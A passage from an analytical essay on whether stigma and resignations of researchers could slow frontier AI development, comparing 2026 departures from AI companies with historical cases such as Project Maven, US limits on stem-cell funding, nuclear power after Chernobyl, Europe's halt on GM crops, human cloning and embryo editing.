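The low response rates leave a lot of room for error. About 14 of Kempner's respondents dropped a study. If none of the 80 people who didn't answer dropped one, the share among all 162 would be 9 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 58 per cent. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but it is hard to say whether it is above or below the 17 per cent found among respondents. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena their answers, while eight others were eager to talk. The uncertainty is greater still in the survey by Clark and colleagues, because only about a tenth of the professors they invited responded.

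Kempner's respondents may also have misremembered, since they were describing decisions from two or three years earlier. She had no comparison group either, and scientists often drop studies for other reasons. Someone whose application was weak might prefer to blame Congress. Others may deny that pressure affected them, as Stanley Walzer did when he stopped screening newborn boys for an extra Y chromosome.

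Most importantly, both surveys reached people who already had successful careers, so they missed students who chose a less controversial subject. People who stay in a stigmatised field are probably better at tolerating hostility than those who avoid it, so surveys of those who stay would understate how many people stigma keeps out.

### Google and Project Maven

AI researchers have given up work on moral grounds before. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from drones, and Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

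The protest changed what Google did, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the project. Other contractors took over, including Palantir, which sells data software to governments. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a contract for Maven software worth up to $480 million, many times the value of Google's original contract. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

The employees won partly because Maven brought in only a tiny part of Google's revenue, while the company badly needed its engineers. People who object to frontier training, by contrast, are asking OpenAI or Anthropic to give up its main business.

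### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so his job was to make models more capable, not safer. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He also acknowledged that his departure alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

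His warning had far more effect than the loss of his labour could have. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as "one of hundreds just like him" in Silicon Valley's AI companies. But according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX agreed.

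David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called OpenAI's culture broken and argued that AI needs safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

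Several others left in the same year. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February, warning that the world was in peril, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was moving to METR to evaluate AI from outside the companies. Shaya Zarkesh, who had built up a team that runs Anthropic's research infrastructure, left around September and later wrote that he was no longer sure the company made the world better, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026).

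These people gave up well-paid jobs for reasons of conscience, but they said little about shame when explaining why. Coxon described "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, and said he made the decision on his own. Robinson wanted companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields and do more research before building much more capable systems, so he would presumably accept such systems if that research succeeded. His position reflects worry about risk more than consequence insensitivity. These resignations are only weak evidence for Miller's theory that researchers leave because other people shun them.

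Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, came closer to applying the kind of pressure Miller had in mind. In October he addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He told them that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. A rebuke from a former teacher may hurt more than the disapproval of strangers. But Bengio wrote that he was not judging those who stayed, and he granted that they had real reasons for staying, such as access to information that outsiders lack.

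He also offered them an alternative in LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, about as much as Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure every two days.

### Why worried researchers stay

Many employees share Coxon's fears and have kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Some staff have tried to organise through a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. The former OpenAI employee who announced it asked those who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". Some employees joked that they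 had lost count of the open letters they had signed, according to The Irish Times. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed one in July.

Coxon thought that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to do their part safely. He said people at Anthropic also believed that nobody else would act responsibly. According to Zarkesh, when employees are convinced that their company will do more good than its competitors, winning the race can begin to look like a good deed, and the company can find it very hard to approve anything that might put it behind.

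Miller expected AI researchers to be easy to shame because they are used to admiration. But some of them have a moral reason for doing the work, and public anger could strengthen it if they conclude that reckless people would take charge once scrupulous ones left.

### Hiring and pay

The best-known laboratories had little trouble attracting staff in the months before Coxon resigned. In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on predicting protein shapes, left Google for Anthropic in June, and two of his former colleagues followed, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, also left Google, for OpenAI.

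Even outside commentators have joined AI companies. Hashim lists economists and philosophers who moved to Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, and worries that companies are absorbing the experts best placed to criticise them. Median pay for American professors of economics, philosophy and political science ranges from $80,000 to $124,000 by subject, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

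Technical staff can earn far more. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports offers of more than $10 million, even from companies that build applications, and a $20 million package for one intern. An Anthropic employee who received $100,000 in shares in 2023 held shares worth about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and limits on selling, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026).

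These are stories about famous people and unusual offers, and most date from before the autumn. Laboratories do not usually publish how many candidates turn them down, or why. A gradual fall in applications from good students could also go unnoticed for a long time. Behavioural genetics gives a reason to look for one, since Miller claimed that the field's critics had deterred students.

High pay makes it costly to leave, but sudden wealth can make it easier. Someone with $23 million can afford to act on her conscience. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public, which would eventually let employees sell their shares. If many then resigned, it would be hard to tell whether they objected to the work or no longer needed the salary.

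### Whether departures reduce capacity

Researchers who leave one frontier developer often join another. When Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026, she said being a co-founder was harming her health. Within days, there were reports that she had returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps build its successors. Such moves can delay projects and unsettle teams, as Exame points out, but the researchers' skills stay in the industry.

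A few resignations remove very little research capacity, even when the people leave the industry. If a laboratory had 2,000 researchers and its research staff grew by half each year, losing a dozen average researchers would set it back by about five days, according to the earlier formula for a single loss. If each contributed ten times as much as the average, the delay would be about seven and a half weeks. These numbers are invented and the calculation ignores replacements, but it suggests that a campaign for resignations would have to persuade either hundreds of researchers or the very best ones to have much effect.

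The people most likely to listen to Bengio may be those whose departure would do little to slow AI. Robinson, Benton and Sharma all worked on safety. If such staff mainly argue for caution, a company may move faster without them and end up with employees who care less about criticism, much as Panofsky thought had happened in behavioural genetics. Before Coxon resigned, Amodei was already worried that more recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. Bengio's letter suggests a different possibility. He argued that safety work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If safety teams do help companies ship models, losing them could cause delays, at least until the companies replaced them.

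Automation will probably weaken the talent chokepoint further, partly because a laboratory that needs fewer researchers can pay each of them more. Exame reports that some researchers also expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work and want to secure their finances while their skills are still scarce, which gives them a reason to stay even as critics ask them to leave.

For a while, though, automation could make a joint walkout more powerful. If a few hundred people direct most of the work AI systems do, they can coordinate more easily than thousands could, and a company would struggle to replace them all at once. They would lose this power once the systems could direct themselves.

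## Natural experiments that measured a slowdown: stem cells, nuclear power and GM crops

Natural experiments can supply the comparison that histories and surveys lack. Suppose a new rule or an accident affects one group but not a similar one. If the two groups followed similar trends before the event and diverged right after it, the event probably caused the divergence.

The method fails if people saw the event coming and had already changed their plans, or if something else happened to the same group at about the same time. A less obvious problem is displacement, where restricted work moves into the comparison group. That group then grows, so the gap between the two groups overstates the worldwide loss.

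Researchers have used this method, or a similar one, to study embryonic stem cells, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The stem cell study is the closest to a real experiment.

### The limit on federal money for stem cells

Of the three technologies, embryonic stem cells faced the opposition closest to moral stigma. These cells can become any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so doctors hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate them from human embryos. The method destroys an embryo two to four days old (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). Many religious conservatives regarded that as killing, which no medical benefit could justify to them.

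Since 1995 Congress had prohibited federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, and Thomson had relied on money from the biotechnology company Geron. In August 2000 NIH invited applications for funding to work on cells that others had already isolated. George W. Bush put the applications on hold after he became president. In August 2001 he announced a compromise that let scientists spend federal money on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) but not on new ones. States and private donors could still fund any stem cell research.

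The rule was fairly mild and even opened the way to the first federal grants for research on these cells. But scientists had expected more, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, which made those lines a poor basis for treatments.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the papers that cited them each year, since anyone who built on that work would normally cite it. They counted papers by American and foreign authors separately, then did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes.

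RNA interference made a good comparison because Americans had pioneered it in the same year and scientists thought it about as important. Laboratories could not easily switch from one field to the other, and Bush's rule did not apply to it. The estimate is essentially a ratio of ratios:

effect = (S_US / S_abroad) / (R_US / R_abroad) − 1

S is the factor by which papers that build on the stem cell work grew, and R is the same factor for papers that build on RNA interference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S was 1.5 in the United States and 3 abroad, while R was 2.5 and 3. Dividing US growth by growth abroad gives 0.5 for stem cells and 0.833 for RNA interference, so the effect would be 0.5 / 0.833 − 1, or a 40 per cent shortfall. The actual result was similar.

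American research was 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

The August rule can't explain most of the 2001 shortfall, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the presidential election discouraged scientists. If so, fear of a restriction can slow research before anyone imposes one. Investors might similarly leave AI because they expect a ban.

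The result held when they used unrelated papers from the same journal issues as the comparison instead of RNA interference. It mostly disappeared when they used research on adult and animal stem cells, leaving only the fall in 2002 and 2003. They had reason to distrust that comparison, because a scientist who could not get money for human embryonic cells might well have turned to adult or animal cells.

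Citation counts would overstate the slowdown if stem cell researchers kept working but avoided citing controversial papers, much as Kempner's scientists removed sensitive words from their grant applications. However, researchers who leave out papers their work depends on risk annoying the colleagues who review it.

The worldwide loss is harder to estimate. Furman and colleagues report no clear change in embryonic stem cell research overall relative to RNA interference. But their model has a separate term for the United States, so that result describes other countries, which seem neither to have slowed down nor to have made up for the lost American work. Before the rule, American and foreign authors wrote similar numbers of follow-on papers. If Americans would otherwise have kept writing half of them, the world lost about 30 per cent of the research in 2002 and 2003 and 15 per cent from 2004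 to 2007. Including 2001, the loss comes to nearly a year and a half of the field's output, assuming every year would have been equally productive.

The delay to discoveries could have been shorter than that if scientists gave up their weakest projects, or longer because they generally thought the new cell lines were more promising than the old ones.

### How American stem cell research recovered

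Scientists with money and connections recovered first. On average, research at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33 per cent relative to research abroad, compared with 46 per cent at other American institutions. The top universities almost completely recovered after 2003, while the others never quite recovered within the study period.

Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this research, including the laboratories, physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. But Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field", because raising private money and equipping a second laboratory took resources from his other work, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

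Other American scientists worked with foreign colleagues. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001, but the rule had no visible effect on it after that. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden had more permissive policies, so a team could do the restricted part of its work abroad.

State governments contributed surprisingly little to the recovery, which began in 2004. Several states, including California, promised money, but none awarded research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

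The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the rule increased total funding because it spurred states, companies and philanthropists to pay for the research. This may be true of funding in the long run, but it doesn't fit the first three years, when American scientists published far less than expected. A backlash can evidently prompt supporters to campaign in response, but laboratories and grants take years to organise. President Obama removed the limit in 2009.

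### Reactor building after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and melted down, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. It was one of the clearest warnings there has been about the dangers of any technology. Most people who turned against nuclear power afterwards feared accidents, so this case is more about worry over risk than moral stigma.

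Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared reactor building in 34 countries before and after the Chernobyl accident. Their preliminary study measures the yearly change in the number of operating reactors, so opening two reactors and closing one counts as an increase of one.

| Change after 1986, in reactors per country per year | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
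|---|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after comparison | −0.30 | −0.70 | no clear change |
| Adjusted for income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Adjusted for each country's own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

Unlike the stem cell study, this one has no unaffected group, because every government had heard of Chernobyl. The closest comparison group is the non-democracies, which slowed down much less than the democracies. Voters and lobbyists can stop a project more easily in a democracy, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if public fear were the cause. But the democracies had about 20 reactors each in 1985, while the others averaged fewer than four. A country that builds many reactors can have a larger drop in construction, whatever the reason for stopping.

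Makarin and colleagues also estimate how many reactors the world is missing. They multiply the smallest estimate for all countries by the number of countries and the 38 years since the accident:

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389

About 440 reactors operate today. By this calculation, the world would otherwise have almost twice as many and would have reached today's total in the early 1990s. The calculation assumes that countries would have kept adding reactors for four decades at the pace of the earlier boom, which seems unlikely even without an accident. France, for example, already got well over half of its electricity from nuclear power and would soon have needed few new reactors.

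The timing is also a problem, because reactors that opened in the late 1980s had been ordered many years earlier. Fear in 1986 could delay a half-built reactor, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) attributes the fall in new reactors in democracies mainly to such delays. But that fear cannot explain any part of the fall that came from a lack of earlier orders.

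Chernobyl also gave nuclear power's competitors an opportunity. In the 1986 election cycle, American fossil fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40 per cent relative to other firms, though that estimate is imprecise. After the accident, but not before it, members of Congress were less likely to vote for nuclear power when these companies gave them more money. In Britain, MPs sponsored by miners' unions began to give more speeches against nuclear power than their colleagues, but they didn't talk more about health in general.

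These patterns make it plausible that public fear has more effect when a powerful industry can profit from it. They do not prove that donations bought votes, since companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds. Qian also found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

### Rival causes of the nuclear decline

The American nuclear industry was in serious trouble well before Chernobyl. Much of that trouble also predated the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which many people blame for it. American utilities ordered their last reactor of the period in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*). About 40 per cent of the cancellations came before 1979.

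Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend to calculate that the United States lost 173 reactors after Chernobyl. But that trend was bound to end once builders had finished the reactors ordered in the early 1970s, because utilities had ordered nothing to follow them. This badly weakens the estimate, since Chernobyl could at most have prevented a revival.

Koomey and Hultman give several economic reasons for the decline. Until the early 1970s, American demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year, and utilities planned their reactors accordingly. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to around 3 per cent. Utilities usually want 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41 per cent more. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which was ruinous for anyone who had to borrow for years before selling any electricity.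 A 1978 law opened the market to independent producers, so investors could no longer count on passing the cost of a failed reactor on to customers.

The industry also harmed itself when some builders started work with as little as a tenth of the design complete. Reactor costs rose in France, Germany and Britain too, although those countries had no accident like Three Mile Island.

Two years later, Hultman and Koomey (2013) still agreed that fear of accidents turned the public against new reactors, but they disagreed with the usual story about how much that mattered compared with the economic obstacles.

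Fear is hard to separate from cost, however, because frightened citizens can make a reactor more expensive. They can sue, demand new safety features, or persuade a regulator to change the rules during construction, and each month of delay adds interest. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) provides some evidence for this. It finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants did not. Environmental leaders at the time worried less about coal, and some preferred it. High wages or expensive land would presumably have raised the cost of both kinds of plant, so local opposition is a more likely cause.

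Safety rules may also have been worth their cost, and regulators would have adopted some of them from experience, without protests. So even a perfect measure of the cost of regulation would not isolate the effect of the backlash.

Germany provides stronger evidence of the power of public opposition, because it closed reactors that already worked. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government shut about half of them, and the last three closed in 2023. High construction costs cannot explain this, since the owners had already paid them. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that the resulting costs to society, largely from air pollution, were 3 to 8 billion euros a year.

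### Nuclear construction today

China kept building reactors. In 2025 work began on ten worldwide, nine in China and one in Russia, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) counts a second Russian reactor. Chinese and Russian designs accounted for 94 per cent of the reactors started over the past decade.

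IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026) reports that world nuclear output reached a record in 2025, and that China has 64 working reactors and another 37 under construction. But The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, an article critical of nuclear power, reports that the rest of the world lost about 50 reactors over 20 years while China gained about 50.

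Makarin and colleagues report that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. The expected cost of two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Chinese labour is cheaper, and Chinese builders have also had constant practice, while American firms had to relearn skills they had barely used for decades. A slowdown can therefore last longer than the public fear that contributed to it.

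Western governments now want more reactors, partly to power AI data centres. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake", according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026). It took 40 years and an energy crisis for official opinion to move this far, and few of the new reactors will open soon.

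### Europe's halt on GM crops

In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops. Several national governments refused to let applications through, though no law required them to, because their voters distrusted the food and the companies selling it. Some opponents feared for their health or for wildlife, while others thought it wrong to alter nature. Many respondents to the American survey described earlier rejected GM food whatever its risks and benefits.

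The EU resumed approving GM products in 2004, after introducing stricter rules on labelling and tracing ingredients. European farmers still grow very little GM food. The main exception is an insect-resistant maize, grown mostly in Spain, which the EU approved before the halt.

Development of GM crops in Europe fell quickly. Companies have little reason to test crops they don't expect to sell, and applications to run field trials in the EU dropped by roughly three-quarters in the three years after 1998.

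The halt may also have affected developers elsewhere. Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett traced the history of 558 GM innovations meant to improve the product itself, such as slower-ripening fruit or more nutritious food. Scientists had made many of the early breakthroughs in the 1980s. According to UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, the work levelled off around 1998 and then declined, although the researchers had expected it to grow as products reached the market.

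Zilberman linked the decline most closely to the European halt and its influence on regulators in other countries. He thought governments had been worried mainly about crops that resist pests, yet the decline extended to crops with better nutrition or flavour. Grace expected this kind of broad damage from opponents who don't distinguish between uses of a technology.

The study is weaker evidence of cause than the work on stem cells, however. It relies heavily on one date, and other things happened at about the same time. The first GM tomato sold in America, a slow-ripening variety introduced in 1994, had already failed commercially. Crops that help farmers control pests and weeds moved through development faster, but they make a poor comparison group because farmers buy them to save money, while a more nutritious tomato sells only if shoppers are willing to eat it. The Council for Biotechnology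 Information, an industry group, paid for part of the study.

Farmers outside Europe kept planting the older kinds of GM crop. By 2009 these covered at least 80 per cent of American soybean, maize and cotton land, according to Choices (2010), a magazine of agricultural economics. The halt kept the crops out of most European fields but did much less to keep them out of the food supply, because European livestock still eat large amounts of imported GM soya.

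The opposition that halted approvals for six years still shaped European law more than 25 years later. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM law also covered gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments agreed on a law to exempt many gene-edited plants, which the EU calls products of new genomic techniques, from most GM rules. They left the final votes for 2026. Plants that carry genes from unrelated species would stay under the old rules.

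### How the three cases compare with frontier AI

Stem cell research in 2001 resembled frontier AI in that a few laboratories held most of the expertise and their scientists badly wanted to continue. But opponents could restrict it through federal grants, which frontier developers hardly need. The recovery was also cheap. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, and private funders seem to have provided a similar amount. Anthropic spends as much on compute and infrastructure in about five hours. If a backlash cut off an AI company's main source of capital, university donors could not replace it.

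Nuclear power is a closer physical match. Reactors and frontier data centres are both enormous, cost billions of dollars and need official permission. However, a reactor can take a decade or more to build, which gives opponents time to change the rules before it earns any money. A data centre that takes two years to build is much less exposed to such changes. Nuclear builders also faced weak demand and rising costs, whereas demand for AI is growing and the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

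When a utility cancelled a reactor, coal and gas plants could supply the electricity instead, and their owners had a strong interest in seeing reactors cancelled. Frontier AI has no comparable rival industry. The firms with the most to gain from a halt at the leading laboratories are probably their competitors, who would want to continue the work themselves.

Displacement also works differently for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor in China cannot supply a house in Germany, so German opponents reduced nuclear power in Germany even if they had no effect on Chinese engineers. But people can use an AI model from almost anywhere. If a country stopped its own developers, its citizens could soon be using a foreign model, much as European farmers feed their animals foreign GM soya.

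GM crops also resemble AI in that private companies develop them and sell them worldwide. The European halt suggests that a large market can influence development abroad by refusing a product, but it most affected products that depended on willing consumers. Companies kept selling seeds to farmers who wanted them. AI developers could similarly sell to businesses and governments if the public were hostile, and more than a billion people already use AI despite their doubts about it.

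Nuclear power and GM crops also differ from frontier AI because opponents mainly restricted the construction or sale of things that engineers already knew how to make. Only the stem cell rule applied directly to frontier research, which recovered faster than nuclear power or GM crops.

| | Size of the slowdown | How long it lasted | Where | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | Follow-on research 59% below the expected level in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07 | About six years | United States, especially outside the leading universities | Privately funded work and joint projects with foreign scientists |
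| Nuclear power | 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors per country per year after Chernobyl, partly for economic reasons | About 40 years in much of the West | Mainly democracies | Construction in China and Russia; fossil fuels replaced some of the lost electricity |
| GM crops | Applications for EU field trials down by roughly three-quarters; work on product quality also declined | Six years without approvals, and little planting since | European Union, with possible effects on developers elsewhere | Farming in the Americas and exports of animal feed to Europe |

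## Case histories of worldwide prohibitions: cloning, embryo editing, psychedelic research and weapons

Miller's argument depends on a stigma holding in rival countries at the same time. The stigmas against nuclear power and GM crops didn't, since China kept building reactors after Chernobyl and American farmers kept planting GM crops after Europe stopped approving them. Miller thought the stigmas against human cloning and chemical weapons had done so. There are a few other candidates: most scientists refuse to make babies from edited embryos, research on psychedelic drugs almost stopped for a generation, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

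These prohibitions have very different legal backing.

| | Main worldwide rule | Is it binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | UN declaration (2005) | No | Nobody |
| Embryo editing | None, only national and regional laws | Only in the countries concerned | National regulators |
| Psychedelic drugs | UN convention (1971) | Yes | Governments, which report to a UN board |
| Chemical weapons | Geneva Protocol (1925) on use; Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) on possession | Yes | International inspectors since 1997 |
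| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | Nobody |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Yes, but five members may keep their weapons, and it does not forbid use | International inspectors, mainly in countries without the weapons |

A prohibition's legal force does not reliably predict whether it will hold. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person, although the UN declaration against human cloning is not binding. The Soviet Union signed the binding treaty on biological weapons and violated it on a vast scale.

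### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. Within days, on 4 March, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and nineteen European countries signed a protocol against it in January 1998. In 2001 nearly nine in ten Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong, which is close to the universal condemnation that one of Miller's critics thought a stigma would need.

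Even so, governments failed to agree on a treaty. Almost all of them wanted to forbid reproductive cloning, or cloning to produce a baby. They disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never implant it. Countries that wanted to ban both kinds always had more votes, but never enough for a binding treaty, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005). In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it, with 84 in favour, 34 against, 37 abstaining and 36 absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). In the United Nations text, the Assembly calls on countries to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, so a government that considers research cloning compatible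 with human dignity can still allow it. Britain and others said the vote would not affect research already under way, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

The same quarrel stopped the US Congress from passing a federal ban. Someone could probably have found a place to clone a person legally, or at least with little risk of prison. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of the first cloned baby, but it never presented the child.

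The rival explanation is that hardly anyone wanted a clone, since infertile couples could already use IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Cloning was also dangerous. The Roslin team used 277 eggs to produce one lamb, and in 2018 Chinese scientists needed more than 60 surrogate mothers to produce two surviving monkeys. A doctor who tried this with women would have had to expect many miscarriages and probably some dying infants, a risk that violates ordinary medical ethics whatever people think of cloning itself.

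Another fertility treatment provides a rough comparison. In 2016 an American doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. The boy's mother carried a fatal disease in the small part of her DNA outside the cell nucleus, and Zhang replaced that part with a donor's. American law effectively prohibited the procedure, so he did it in Mexico. Nobody seems to have done the same for cloning. The comparison cannot completely separate the two explanations, though, because Zhang had both a more desperate patient and less shame to fear.

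There is some demand for cloning. People pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog, and a few bereaved parents might want to clone a dead child. Stigma may well have kept clinics from serving them. But even without stigma, the danger and low demand would probably have prevented nearly all human cloning, so the case is little evidence of whether stigma can stop something that powerful people want.

The prohibition did not stop cloning research either. Researchers have cloned cattle, horses, dogs and monkeys, and in 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. By then many laboratories had lost interest in research cloning because scientists had discovered in 2006 how to turn adult cells into very similar cells.

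### Embryo editing

Demand is stronger for embryo editing, in which a scientist changes an embryo's DNA so that the child and the child's descendants carry the change. It became practical after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR on twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned him within about a day, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. China then changed its law, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), which summarises a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely. Since 2021 a Chinese scientist who implants an edited embryo can get up to seven years in prison. He Jiankui is now free and still does gene editing research,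 without government support.

China punished its own gene-editing pioneer, although many people in the West had expected it to exploit foreign squeamishness about genetics. This is good evidence that geopolitical rivals can share a stigma. But China gave up very little by doing so. Three children with an altered gene brought no economic or military advantage, and even a programme to breed cleverer citizens would take 20 years to produce an adult.

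In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapists called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on embryo editing, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They argued that nobody could yet make editing safe and that the world lacked the necessary rules and ethical agreement. They wanted stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for scientists who went ahead without approval, and limits on those scientists' access to equipment and materials. Professionals in the field, rather than an angry public, proposed these measures, which are close to Miller's list of chokepoints.

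The organisations had an interest of their own, because many members of the alliance sell or develop treatments that edit a patient's cells without making changes that children would inherit. They warned that a premature attempt to edit embryos could damage the credibility of the whole field. Fear of stigma by association can thus lead people inside an industry to police it. AI has no obvious equivalent at the frontier, because the companies with the most to lose from a scandal are the ones training the largest models.

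The supporters of the moratorium also give the best statement of the rival explanation. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, put lack of medical need first among their reasons, ahead of safety and ethics. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. If one parent carries one copy of a gene that causes disease on its own, each embryo has a one in two chance of inheriting it, so the chance that all of n embryos are affected is

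(1/2)^n

For five embryos that is about 3 per cent. If a disease requires a faulty copy of a gene from each parent, and both parents carry one, the chance that all five embryos have the disease is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1 per cent.

Real patients are less fortunate than this suggests, because IVF may yield few embryos and many never become a baby. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a New York couple trying to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF gave them one healthy embryo, which they lost in a miscarriage. They have donated three affected embryos to editing research and invested in the company doing it. So the medical demand is small but intense. The market would be much larger if parents could edit for traits such as intelligence, which some companies already screen embryos for.

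Three American start-ups that aimed to edit embryos for pregnancy appeared in 2025, according to Undark (2026). An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society reports that two have closed, Bootstrap Bio in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics in March 2026, and that the companies cited money and internal conflict. Stigma may have made money harder to raise, but start-ups in fields without stigma also fail for these reasons.

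The third, Preventive, has raised about $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and it promises not to run human trials until it has established that the procedure is safe, according to Business Standard (2025). A reporter who investigated the company told KQED that it was exploring work in other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. News of these companies led the three professional organisations to repeat their call in November 2025 in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

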